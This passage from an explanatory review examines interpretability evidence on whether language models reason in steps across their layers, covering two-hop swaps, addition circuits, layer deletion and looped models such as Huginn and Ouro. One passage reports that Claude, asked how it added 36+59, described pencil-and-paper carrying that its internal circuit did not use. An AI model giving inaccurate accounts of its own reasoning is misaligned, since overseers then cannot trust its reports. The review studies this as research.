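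The high score for countries is good evidence that some models combined facts without having learned the question and answer together. However, the sample is small, with only 166 of the 7,232 questions having a country as the middle term, compared with 6,975 that have a year. The filter can't exclude every text in which a model might have seen the two names together, but the strong results for some types of question remained when the researchers also used Google Search to check for such texts.

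These scores alone don't show how the models reached their answers. Yang and colleagues found that the middle term was represented in the hidden states more often for the types of question that models answered well. This correlation is consistent with a hidden chain of thought but doesn't establish one.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts by changing a single fact in a model's weights. If the model works out a two-hop answer from that fact, the answer should change too. According to a survey by Pan and colleagues, researchers traced failures of such edits to "shortcut neurons" that linked the first and last terms directly. The survey also describes small transformers trained from scratch on artificial facts. These models first memorized the combinations they had seen, and a general circuit for combining facts gradually replaced the memorized answers. A large model could be at different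 stages of this process for different subjects, so whether it reasons in two steps may depend on the subject.

The swaps by Gurnee and colleagues address the objection differently, because they work even on questions that a model might have memorized. The spider question would almost certainly fail the SOCRATES filter, since many texts about spiders mention both their webs and their eight legs. But replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, which would not have happened if the 8 had come only from a memorized link between webs and eight.

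The model may still combine two-step reasoning with a memorized shortcut, because the swap may only have given 6 enough support to outweigh a memorized link to 8. A success rate of 70% therefore means that changing the middle term was enough to determine the answer to 70% of the questions, despite any shortcut. It doesn't show that the model relies entirely on two-step reasoning for those questions.

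### A replication on an open model

Anthropic shared a draft of the paper with Nanda, who worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to repeat some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They computed the Jacobian lens from only 25 prompts and had to write new test questions that suited the model's abilities. They swapped the intermediate results and also swapped the answers directly, which Gurnee and colleagues had done only to compare depths.

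Several of the results replicated. The lens showed the expected intermediate results in multilingual prompts, and swapping them had the expected effect. The experiment with misspelled words also worked. Nanda counts the word-association test as a success despite its low scores, because the dataset accepted only one correct answer and the lens still ranked related words highly. The tests with poems and arithmetic did not replicate. Nanda says this could be due to mistakes in the replication or the model's weaker abilities.

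The two-hop result is the most important one here. Swapping the answer directly worked better than swapping the intermediate result, whose weak effect on the answer had at first looked like a partial success. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors may be related in the way the toy model assumes. On some individual prompts, the two swaps were about equally effective, as the toy model predicts.

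Nanda doubts that this explains the results for Claude, because the intermediate swap took effect earlier there, and he accepts the paper's main claim that models store and use intermediate results. That seems reasonable, especially since related vectors can't easily explain the experiment with the A and B choices. But the replication did not confirm the central two-hop finding on a second family of models. It is also only weak evidence against the finding, since Qwen may have answered these questions by a simpler method than Claude uses on harder ones.

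In a finding that was not in the original paper, the team also saw that the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" or "this sentence" when Qwen read puns, lines of poetry or crossword clues. These tokens seem to represent the task of working out how to interpret an ambiguous sentence, rather than a fact on the way to an answer. Pushing the hidden states away from them made Qwen more likely to miss the point. For example, it responded to a pun about a boiled egg being "hard to beat" with a list of health benefits.

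This is only preliminary evidence that Qwen uses these representations. The researchers chose the prompts by hand, and pushing at any single position had no effect. Removing the vectors instead of pushing against them also had little effect. If later layers relied on these tokens, one would expect removing them to have an effect, although Nanda notes that removing a lens vector may remove only a fraction of the concept.

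### What the failed swaps leave open

On the original 50 two-hop questions, the swap failed in 30% of trials with the two larger Claude models and 46% with Haiku 4.5. Strong memorized links between the subject and the answer could explain some of these failures.

The lens may also have missed the representation that the model used. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, did not change the answer. But when Gurnee and colleagues made the swap with the template lens, which can represent whole names, the answer changed to "German". Across 112 pairs of concepts, J-lens swaps succeeded significantly less often for names longer than one token, but template-lens swaps did not. In these cases, the failed J-lens swap did not show whether the model used the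 intermediate result.

Long names can't explain the failures on the 50 questions, because every intermediate result in those questions is a single token. Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues points to a different cause. They took prompts such as "the capital of France is" and swapped the named country, month, animal or number for another of the same kind. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but only sometimes with months, rarely with animals and never with numbers. Most failures occurred when the original word's J-lens vector was only weakly present in the hidden state before the swap.

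Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101 successes, so some of the original swaps had apparently changed the hidden state in the right direction but not far enough. But a stronger swap is weaker evidence about the normal computation, since a large enough change may produce an answer through a route that the model would otherwise hardly use. Nanda's alternative explanation is also most plausible for countries, where the method works best. It is less plausible for the spider example, because it is harder to see how "8" could be made from a general idea of spiders and the idea of a number. However, the spider example may not be typical if swaps rarely work for animals.

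The results for numbers have at least two explanations. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or represent them in J-space-like directions that don't match the vectors for the number words. Nanda's account of why models have shared directions suggests why the lens might miss a concept. Many parts of a network need a common format to write and read the same concept, but two circuits can use a private format for an intermediate result that one produces and only the other reads. A J-lens swap could then fail to change that result even if it is essential to the answer.

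Running the swaps on questions like those in SOCRATES would help to separate these explanations, because memorized links between the starting name and the answer should be rare there. If the swaps succeeded much more often than on ordinary two-hop questions, shortcuts would probably explain many of the earlier failures. If they failed just as often on questions that the model answered correctly, it would be more likely that the model had used an intermediate result in a form the lens can't capture.

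## Evidence that layers refine a guess or work in parallel

Swapping "spider" for "ant" worked on a question that needs one fact before the other. Many tasks have no such order, and in some, researchers have found computations that run in parallel and combine only near the end. Researchers have also deleted, reversed and shuffled layers, often with surprisingly little loss of performance.

### Adding 36 and 59

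The Anthropic researchers who traced the route from Dallas to Austin also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it completed with 95. To find out what each feature responds to, they measured its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Some features turned out to respond to rough sizes and others to last digits. The attribution graph for 36+59 had two main paths:

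- On the first path, a feature for adding something near 57 activates a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. This in turn activates a feature for sums near 92.
- On the second path, features for the last digits activate a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. This activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

The paths then merge. The nearest numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer, so the two results are enough to settle the answer even though the estimate is off by 3.

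On paper, most people would add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1. They need the carried 1 before they can finish the tens. Claude's circuit makes its estimate without first computing the last digit. The estimate also makes carrying unnecessary, because it rules out 85, the answer we would get if we forgot to carry.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the pencil-and-paper method, including carrying the 1. The graph for the sum in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, so Claude hadn't used that method. The researchers propose that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do sums by a separate process.

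The model uses both "near 92" and "ends in 5" as intermediate results. It reaches each through its own ordered steps, but neither result depends on the other, so the reasoning as a whole has no single sequence.

The researchers found the same feature for 6 + 9 active in very different text. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude correctly predicted the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The last-digit path therefore affects the output as the graph suggests.

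Spelling out an acronym can be even more parallel. Asked to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "BOMB". In the graph, each word separately raised the score of outputs with its letter in the right place, and these effects were never combined into a representation of the finished word. Claude also gave a probability of about 10% to misspellings such as "BOMH" and "BOMOB", which is consistent with each word contributing its letter separately.

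### Hundreds, tens and units

Open models also seem to split addition into parts, though in a different way. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) studied sums of three-digit numbers, such as 347 + 231 = 578, in *Modular Arithmetic*. Llama 3 has a single token for 578, so it must compute all three digits in one forward pass.

The researchers looked for neurons in the feed-forward parts whose activity distinguished the sums in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units. They ran the model on one sum with the answer 578 and another, such as 261 + 512 = 773, then copied the activity of the units neurons from the second run into the first. If these neurons handle only the units, the first answer should change from 578 to 573.

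With the units neurons copied, Llama 3 8B gave exactly the predicted answer in 51% of 200 additions, compared with 33% for the tens neurons and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The neurons for all three columns came from the same range of layers, roughly 15 to 24 in the smaller model. The model therefore seems to work on the columns in parallel, whereas addition on paper goes through them from right to left.

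These success rates come from whichever cut-off for choosing neurons worked best. The main experiments also left out sums with carries. Without carries, the columns are independent, so they don't need to be computed in order. Baeumel and colleagues report that sums with carries use the same mechanisms, which is the more important result for this question.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Belrose and colleagues deleted individual layers from transformers, repeating a test that Veit and colleagues had run on image networks. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer hardly raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

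In 2024, Lad and colleagues tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models on a million tokens of varied text. They deleted each layer in turn or swapped it with its neighbour, without retraining the models. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, but deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, and so was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. In the middle of the network, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one of them, which means that many layers still do something useful in the wrong order.

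Lad and colleagues attribute this robustness to an ensemble of shallow paths. They divide the network's processing into four stages (detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening) and place most of the combining of paths in the third. Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens appear around the middle of the network and are most common about 85% of the way through. In the last few layers, neurons that lower scores outnumber them.

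To look for voting, the researchers trained decoders to predict from these neurons whether the next token would be "ing". Decoders that used a group of neurons did better than every decoder that used only one, and some did better than the model itself. This shows that the neurons hold complementary information, which is consistent with voting, but the model may not combine that information the way the decoders do.

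Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes to Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. They reversed or shuffled the order of a block of middle layers. They also tested a parallel version, in which every layer in the block received the same input and their outputs were averaged. No layer in the block could then use another's output, so the block could not carry out a chain of steps. On most benchmarks, performance fell only gradually as the block grew. In the parallel version, the exception was GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems.

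Two of their results don't fit the idea that layers simply refine a guess. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one did more damage than skipping them, although copies should work fairly well if every layer makes the same kind of improvement. Running the parallel block three times, feeding the averaged output back in each time, also worked better than running it once, so some layers apparently depend on what others produce.

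### Would a missing layer break a chain?

If each layer performed one indispensable reasoning step, deleting a layer should ruin the answer, as deleting a line can ruin a written calculation. If the model still answers correctly, that counts against this claim, but it doesn't rule out layers being reasoning steps, because a chain can take other forms.

Steps and layers needn't match one to one. In the made-up network that worked out (3+5)×2, deleting layer 2 would remove the 8, while deleting layer 5 would change little. Pan and colleagues describe research that found four distinct stages in how a model answered a question that needed only one fact. The model first enriched its representation of the subject and extracted information from it, then did the same for the relation the question asked about.

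Several layers may also do the same work. The Anthropic researchers used a tool that describes each layer separately to study the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and found a path of seven consecutive features that all stood for Copenhagen, so six would remain if one of those layers were missing. They also saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds kept reinforcing each other. The model therefore took a step from the city to the country and also refined both representations over many layers. The researchers' main tool merges such repeated features into one, which makes its graphs easier to read but hides the refinement.

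The third problem is that these results are averages. A model may make the same prediction for 95 tokens out of 100 after a deletion. But if only three of the 100 need several steps of reasoning, all three could be among the five whose predictions changed. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that their averages could hide effects on particular kinds of token.

### Where one layer matters a great deal

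Tests on mathematics give a different picture. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, switched off one layer at a time in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off layer 23 in Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 in Llama, cut accuracy on maths problems by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were 10–30%. The same layers were critical in versions of the models with different later training, including versions trained to reason.

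Answer length could explain part of this contrast. Suppose a deletion spoils 1% of tokens at random, and one bad token ruins an answer. A 100-token maths solution would then fail 63% of the time, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, while a two-token trivia answer would fail only 2% of the time. The deletion would lower maths scores much more than trivia scores even if no layer were specialised for reasoning.

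Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* by testing sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. They checked only the first token of the answer, so the model had to do the calculation in a single pass. Deleting a layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B substantially reduced accuracy over 200 sums, so the damage to maths did not come only from small errors accumulating in long solutions.

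This is a good reply to the earlier deletion tests, but it doesn't prove there is a chain, because deleting the layer that looks up last digits would also ruin a sum that the model computes on two parallel paths. A more informative experiment would compare (7 + 5) − 6 with its two parts, 7 + 5 and 12 − 6. If the model works in steps, the addition and the subtraction might depend on different layers, and the full calculation might depend on both sets.

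The form of the test also matters. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that deleting early layers from the same Llama model lowered its accuracy on a multiple-choice maths test by at most six percentage points, and that deleting middle layers also did some damage. Shrestha and colleagues found a similar gap when they removed a quarter of Llama's layers and retrained the rest on the original model's answers. The smaller model kept about 90% of the original's performance on multiple-choice tests and 63.4% on tasks where it had to write out an answer.

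### The upper half of the network

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked more directly whether layers build on one another. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems, skipped one layer at a time, and measured how this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream:

effect on layer l = |c_l − c'_l| / |c_l|

Here c_l is the vector that layer l adds in a normal run, and c'_l is the vector it adds when an earlier layer is missing. An effect of 0 means layer l added the same vector in both runs. The researchers took the largest effect over all positions and problems, because a layer might use an earlier result only rarely.

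Skipping a layer in the lower half often changed what later layers did, while skipping one in the upper half changed them much less but still affected next-token prediction. The upper layers thus seem to make important but largely independent adjustments. The logit lens supports this reading, since its predictions began to approach the final output at about the depth where layers began to affect one another much less.

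In a variant of this test, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping most layers in the upper half had almost no effect, so later positions barely depended on what those layers had computed. Some decline is unavoidable, because the last layer at one position can't affect any later position and a layer near the top has few layers left to influence. But this doesn't explain why the effect dropped so abruptly near the middle.

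They also compared two Qwen models, one with 28 layers and one with 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's hidden states from the smaller model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway up in both. They concluded that the deeper model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers. That seems plausible for most of what the hidden states contain, but a small new computation could be important for reasoning and hardly affect the map's average error.

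Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with ((4 + 17) × 2) + 7 is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this conclusion. In Claude Opus 4.5, changing the intermediate results 21 or 42 altered the answer only when the change was made well inside the upper half of the layers, so later layers used both results. The two studies used different models and tasks. Most tokens in a written GSM8K solution need only a small piece of reasoning, because the solution already contains the earlier results.

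### Whether harder problems use deeper layers

If a model reasons in steps across its layers, a problem with more steps might be expected to use more of them. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

depth score = Σ (l × e_l) / Σ e_l

The importance e_l is the average effect of layer l on later layers at later positions. The score is the average layer number, weighted by importance. In a three-layer network, importances of 1, 2 and 1 give a score of 2, while importances of 1, 1 and 2 give 2.25. The researchers computed the score for maths problems of increasing difficulty and for MQuAKE questions with increasing numbers of hops, using 20 examples at each level, and it did not rise in either case.

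Csordás and colleagues also replaced the hidden state of one token at a time with an uninformative average. In a simple arithmetic prompt, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network, and those needed for later steps did not matter for longer than the others. They took this as a sign that the model doesn't combine partial results. However, attention could first copy all the numbers to the last position, and later layers could then do the calculation there step by step. Replacing the hidden states of the original tokens after that would have no effect.

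Their additional experiments suggest that training is part of the explanation. Standard transformers they trained from scratch on maths problems did use more depth for later steps, at least in the few examples they examined. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model mostly did not have this effect.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the work to models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One of their measures compares the direction of what each layer adds with the direction of the hidden state. In the lower part of the network, layers tend to cancel some of what is there, and higher up they tend to strengthen it. The depth of this change, as a fraction of all the layers, was:

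| Model | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | GSM8K (school maths) | AIME24 (maths contest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Effective depth doesn't rise steadily with difficulty, and it is no higher overall for the DeepSeek versions, which learned to write long chains of thought. Hu and colleagues infer that these models reason better because they write more, without deeper computation for each token. But the researchers describe their measures as somewhat unstable. For one small model, the effective depth measured with the logit lens was 7% of the layers on GSM8K, 75% on HellaSwag and 89% on AIME24.

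In April 2026, Curth and colleagues returned to the question with a more controlled task. In a two-hop story, John might be Michael's son and Elizabeth John's sister, and the model had to say how Elizabeth was related to Michael. Longer stories had up to ten links. The answer was always a single token, so the model could not write out intermediate steps.

Curth and colleagues' results partly contradict the earlier studies. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers began to appear in the logit lens several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference and also performed poorly. Curth and colleagues suspect that the earlier work missed this because it defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens.

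They also used activation patching to follow a single relationship through the network. They changed one word, such as "brother" to "father", and then restored the original hidden state at one position and layer to see whether the original answer returned. In longer stories, information moved from the changed word to other positions at shallower layers. Models therefore used more layers for long stories partly by starting earlier. A depth score would not detect this, because it rises only when the important computation moves to deeper layers.

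The evidence for an ordered chain was weaker. Pretrained models took in the individual relationships in no consistent order, although most took in the last one last. After Curth and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, the models followed a clearer order, but it went from the end of the story to the beginning. Answers to harder stories also became readable at later layers. However, this training made the models lose their general ability to produce language, and they did worse on stories longer than those in training.

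Lighter training that adjusted only the attention parts preserved the models' language ability and worked on longer stories. After this training, the logit lens showed no difference in depth between easy and hard stories, but patching still showed that the models used more layers for hard ones. So the choice of method can affect whether a model seems to use its depth adaptively. Ordinary models may also have less freedom to adapt their depth, because they need many of their layers for other aspects of language.

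*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) gives further evidence that harder problems don't necessarily use deeper layers. It studies a chess network that takes a player's rating as part of its input. Raising the rating from 700 to 2,500 moved the average position of the attention heads that affected the network's choice 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper. Harder puzzles did not produce a consistent shift of this kind.

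Even a clear link between difficulty and depth would not show that the layers form a chain, because refining a guess could also take more layers on a hard story. To distinguish a chain from refinement, we need to know what the extra layers compute.

### When one result determines the next

*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) offers a test for whether depth helps models that learn a task from examples in their prompt. In its theory, depth helps only when information found by one layer changes what the next layer attends to. Otherwise, a shallow model could collect the same information all at once. In trained deep transformers, changing the intermediate representations changed what later layers attended to, as the theory predicts.

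Two-hop questions pass this test when the model has no shortcut. Sums with brackets can pass too, and the patching results for Claude Opus 4.5 are good evidence that at least one kind does. The sum 36+59 fails because both paths start from the same two numbers and neither affects which information the other uses. Acronyms and sums without carries fail for the same reason. The processing of much ordinary text seems closer to refinement, since small changes in the order of the layers do little harm.

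Many tasks combine parallel and sequential processing. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a pregnant patient with several symptoms and asked which other symptom to check for. Features for the different symptoms in parallel activated features for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, and more weakly for gallbladder disease. The preeclampsia features then led to the answer, visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder disease.

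The same vector can be both a guess and an intermediate result. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 raised the score of "9" as a possible output. Together with features for the rest of the expression, they also activated the features that led to 27. If a lens showed "9" first and "27" a few layers later, a reader could correctly call the 9 both an early guess that the model corrected and an intermediate result.

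## Models that run the same layers many times

Looped transformers run some or all of their layers several times per forward pass. If depth can work like a written chain of thought in any model, it is most likely to do so in these, because a model also writes a chain of thought by running the same network repeatedly.

### Eight layers and many rounds

Huginn-3.5B, an open model from 2025 with 3.5 billion parameters, has only eight layers. It predicts a token as follows:

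1. Two opening layers turn the embeddings of the text into a first encoding, e.
2. The program fills a second set of hidden states, s_0, with random numbers.
3. Four repeated layers combine e with s_0 to produce s_1. The same four layers then combine e with s_1 to produce s_2, and so on.
4. After r rounds, two closing layers process s_r, and the output matrix turns the result into scores for the next token.

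If R stands for the four repeated layers, each round computes

s_r = R(e, s_(r−1))

A forward pass with r rounds therefore runs 2 + 4r + 2 layers, which is 68 layers for 16 rounds and 260 for 64. The number of weights is the same in both cases.

In this design, as in a written chain of thought, the model uses the same weights at every step, and a user can allow more steps for a harder problem. An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer and a fixed number of layers.

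Reusing the weights should also help with two-hop questions. Suppose an ordinary model works out "spider" in layer 40, but layer 30 stores how many legs a spider has. Layer 30 has already run, so the model can't use the fact in this pass. In a looped model, the layer that stores the fact runs again in the next round.

Huginn could calculate 2 × 3 + 1 by producing 6 in an early round and 7 in a later one, but its design doesn't require this. It could also produce 7 in the first round and give that answer a higher probability in each later round.

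### Two lenses on Huginn

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for the first pattern. They used 2,000 arithmetic problems with three single-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2. The prompt told Huginn to return only the answer and gave four examples without written steps. They ran Huginn for 16 rounds.

They read the hidden states with the logit lens and with a second method, the coda lens, which passes a hidden state through the closing layers, C, before applying the output matrix:

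coda lens(s) = softmax(W_U × norm(C(norm(s))))

The coda lens shows what Huginn would predict if the loop stopped at a given point. It is a more powerful decoder than the logit lens because it contains two transformer layers.

The two lenses often disagreed. On the first 100 sums, the logit lens mostly showed numbers after the first three repeated layers but almost none after the fourth, where its top tokens included "unity" and "friendships". The coda lens showed "6", "5" and "1" for the same fourth-layer hidden state, but words such as "answer" and "clarification" after the first layer. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer's output has an unusual form because it has to work as input to both the next round and the closing layers.

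A researcher who used only one lens at one layer could therefore conclude either that Huginn was processing numbers or that it wasn't, depending on the lens and layer. For their main test, Lu and colleagues used each lens at the layer where it worked best, which was the third for the logit lens and the fourth for the coda lens. They kept only the sums that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, which left 67 of the 2,000.

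The curves for both results climbed quickly in the first few rounds. The intermediate result never clearly led, and the final answer ranked higher on average. But in most examples, Lu and colleagues saw the two ranks reverse around round 6. They suggested that the model might be reconsidering the answer in light of the intermediate result, but left this for later research.

They also tested Huginn on the school maths problems in GSM8K, without letting it write any steps:

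| Rounds | Layers run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 3.11% |
| 8 | 36 | 4.47% |
| 16 | 68 | 4.78% |
| 32 | 132 | 4.93% |
| 64 | 260 | 4.70% |
| 128 | 516 | 4.93% |
| 256 | 1,028 | 4.62% |

When Huginn ran 64 rounds and could write out its reasoning, it scored 24.87% under strict scoring and 38.13% under more flexible scoring. Without written reasoning, running about fifty times as many layers raised its score by less than two percentage points.

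### How far the negative result goes

The GSM8K scores are the strongest evidence here because they don't depend on a lens. Huginn's later rounds don't replace written reasoning, whatever else they do. The rank curves are much weaker evidence that no chain exists.

Huginn answered only 19% of the sums correctly, so the lack of a visible chain may mean only that it is bad at arithmetic. Some of its 67 correct answers could also be lucky guesses, especially since they are all single digits. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger ordinary model, showed 21, 42 and 49 in order on a longer sum, and patching confirmed the order. So the absence of visible steps in Huginn can't be a general result about depth, and a better looped model might behave differently.

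The curves also have only one reading per round. Four layers run between readings, which might be enough to compute both 6 and 7. Both numbers would then appear in the same round even if the network had worked out 6 first. Lu and colleagues plotted the other repeated layers too and found no handoff there, but those curves also have only one reading per round.

Their baseline was the word "the", although an unrelated digit would have been more informative.

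A method can also miss information that is present. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) showed this with Ouro-1.4B, another looped model, by testing whether a linear probe could recover one of the question's digits from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. An ordinary probe succeeded only 15–23% of the time, where chance is 10%. A probe trained on the differences between prompts that varied only in that digit succeeded 92–97% of the time, so the hidden state did contain the digit. Lu and colleagues used lenses instead of trained probes, but a lens can fail in the same way.

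Finally, they didn't change any hidden states, so their experiment can't show whether Huginn used the 6. They say activation patching might uncover a chain that their lenses missed.

In January 2026, Tristan von Busch re-examined Huginn in a five-week project for BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. Von Busch reproduced the differences between layers and lenses, and found that the decoded answers to arithmetic and logic problems sometimes changed from wrong to right over the rounds. Von Busch takes this as a sign that people may be able to monitor latent reasoning. But this change fits iterative refinement better than a chain of thought, unless the early wrong answers were intermediate results, such as a 6 on the way to 7.

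### Why extra rounds may add nothing

Studies of how the hidden states move from round to round help explain why Huginn's scores stopped rising. Take a loop with a single number as its state:

s_r = 0.5 × s_(r−1) + 3

Suppose a loop halves a number and adds 3 each round. Starting from 0, it produces 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, approaching 6. Starting from 10, it produces 8, 7, 6.5 and also approaches 6. Once it reaches 6, every further round gives 6 again. The number 6 is called a fixed point, and a loop that has reached a fixed point can't take any new steps.

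In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looked for fixed points in four looped models on 256 GSM8K problems. They used the hidden states after 128 rounds as an approximate end point and measured how far the states after each earlier round were from it. Huginn and two of the others settled quickly, but Ouro-1.4B kept drifting.

When a model loops several layers, its hidden states can settle into a repeating cycle rather than a single state. Suppose the loop has two layers, f and g, and applying both returns the state x unchanged, so that g(f(x)) = x. Let y = f(x). Then g(y) = x, so the hidden state alternates between x and y for as long as the loop repeats. Blayney and colleagues found cycles like this in most of the models. Such cycles could also explain the regular swings in Lu and colleagues' lens readings. A lens that reads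 x well and y badly would show these swings even after the model had stopped computing anything new.

Even if the hidden states eventually settle, the first few rounds could still form a short chain of thought. In Huginn, hidden states became much more useful for answering multiple-choice science questions over roughly the first ten rounds, then stopped improving. Blayney and colleagues call this iterative conceptual refinement.

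In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) tested how much Huginn's later rounds depend on its earlier ones. They took pairs of prompts that differed in one word, started Huginn on one prompt, and fed in the encoding e from the other from a chosen round onward. The output changed to the second prompt's answer in all 30 runs, even when the switch came at round 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two rounds, and the new one was near the top of the ranking within about four.

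This is good evidence against a long chain on these prompts. If round 12 had been building on conclusions from rounds 1 to 11, Huginn should have needed more than the few remaining rounds to reach the new answer. It seems to keep recomputing the answer from the prompt instead. When the question was about the capital of the country famous for sushi, Wang and Reid could read the answer "Tokyo" by round 2 or 3 and in every later part of the loop. They used a lens fitted separately for different parts of the loop.

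Their prompts were simple, and Huginn did poorly on harder ones. It answered only 28% of their two-hop questions before any intervention. Swapping the middle term then produced the predicted answer in 5 of 90 trials. We can conclude little from this, because the model usually couldn't answer the questions even without the swap.

### Ouro's four rounds

Ouro is a better test because it is more capable. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduces versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and reports that they match ordinary models of up to 12 billion on many benchmarks. Both run their entire stack of layers four times. The larger one has 48 layers, so a forward pass includes 192 layer runs. Ouro's developers trained it to predict the next token after each pass through the stack, whereas Huginn's training scored only the output of the closing layers.

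Shalev Merin tested Ouro-1.4B on GSM8K problems, which it answered without written steps. Its accuracy was 6.5% after one round and 23% after four. Almost all of the gain came in the second round, which also improved results on tests without arithmetic. Looping helps here, but the scores don't show that it helps by adding reasoning steps.

Some of Wang and Reid's readings do look like steps. They gave Ouro-2.6B the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In the first round, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "boots" and "footwear". In the second, it showed "Italy", which stayed readable through the last two rounds. For 47 + 38, the state at the end of the second round gave "eighty", but the answer didn't settle until the fourth.

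Changing the hidden states gave a result less like a chain of thought. Wang and Reid repeated Gurnee and colleagues' 192 swaps, such as France for China in a question about a capital. The swaps worked in 38% of trials when made in rounds 2 to 4, but in only 21% when made in round 2 alone. In the round 2 trials that failed, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of that round but fell to 44 by the end of round 4, while the original answer returned to first place.

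The later rounds often undid a change made in an earlier round, apparently by working out the original concept again from the rest of the hidden states. In a written chain, by contrast, changing one line tends to change the lines that depend on it. Wang and Reid describe both looped models as refining their answers iteratively. But removing the ten strongest lens directions in round 2 left only 6 of 42 previously correct answers intact, so the later rounds usually couldn't make up for a change that large.

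Blayney and colleagues' results suggest the same kind of repetition. Each round of Ouro went through stages similar to those of a complete ordinary transformer. At the end of a round, the hidden states were close to a prediction of the next token. The first layers of the next round then turned them back into a more general representation. Each round therefore seems more like a whole forward pass with a better starting point than like one step of a calculation.

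### A question that needs the second round

Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, found clearer evidence that one round can prepare the next. They wrote small scenes with four people, four boxes and four colours, using sentences such as "Box D contains blue" and "Bob has box D", and asked the model for the colour in Bob's box. All the sentences about colours came before the sentences about people, so when the model processed "Box D contains blue", it had no information yet about who had the box.

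After one round, both Ouro models correctly answered nearly all questions about a single sentence. On the two-hop question, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 58.3% after the first round to 93.8% after the third, and the larger model's rose from 65.3% to 99.5%. Looping therefore helped mostly with combining the two facts.

Mu and Wang then tested the queries, the vectors that attention heads use to select which positions to read from. They took questions that the model got wrong after round 1 and right after round 3. During round 1, they replaced the queries at the last position with those from round 3 and left the earlier positions unchanged. The smaller model then chose the right colour in 90% of cases and the larger model in 97%. With queries from a different question, the models were right only 24% and 21% of the time, about as often as random guessing among the four colours.

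The later queries might have contained the answer itself. To test this, Mu and Wang moved queries from one scene to a second scene in which Bob had a different box. If the queries contained the answer, the models should have given the colour from the first scene, but if they contained the box, the models should have looked up that box's colour in the second scene. The models gave the looked-up colour in 45% and 48% of cases and the first scene's colour in 13% and 8%.

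This looks like two steps, in which the network works out which box to look for and a later round finds what is in it. The evidence is imperfect because the looked-up colour accounted for fewer than half of the choices. In the larger model, another 35% matched the position of a sentence in the list, so some queries may have specified a position, such as "the third line". On natural questions, the transfer worked less well, and only in the larger model.

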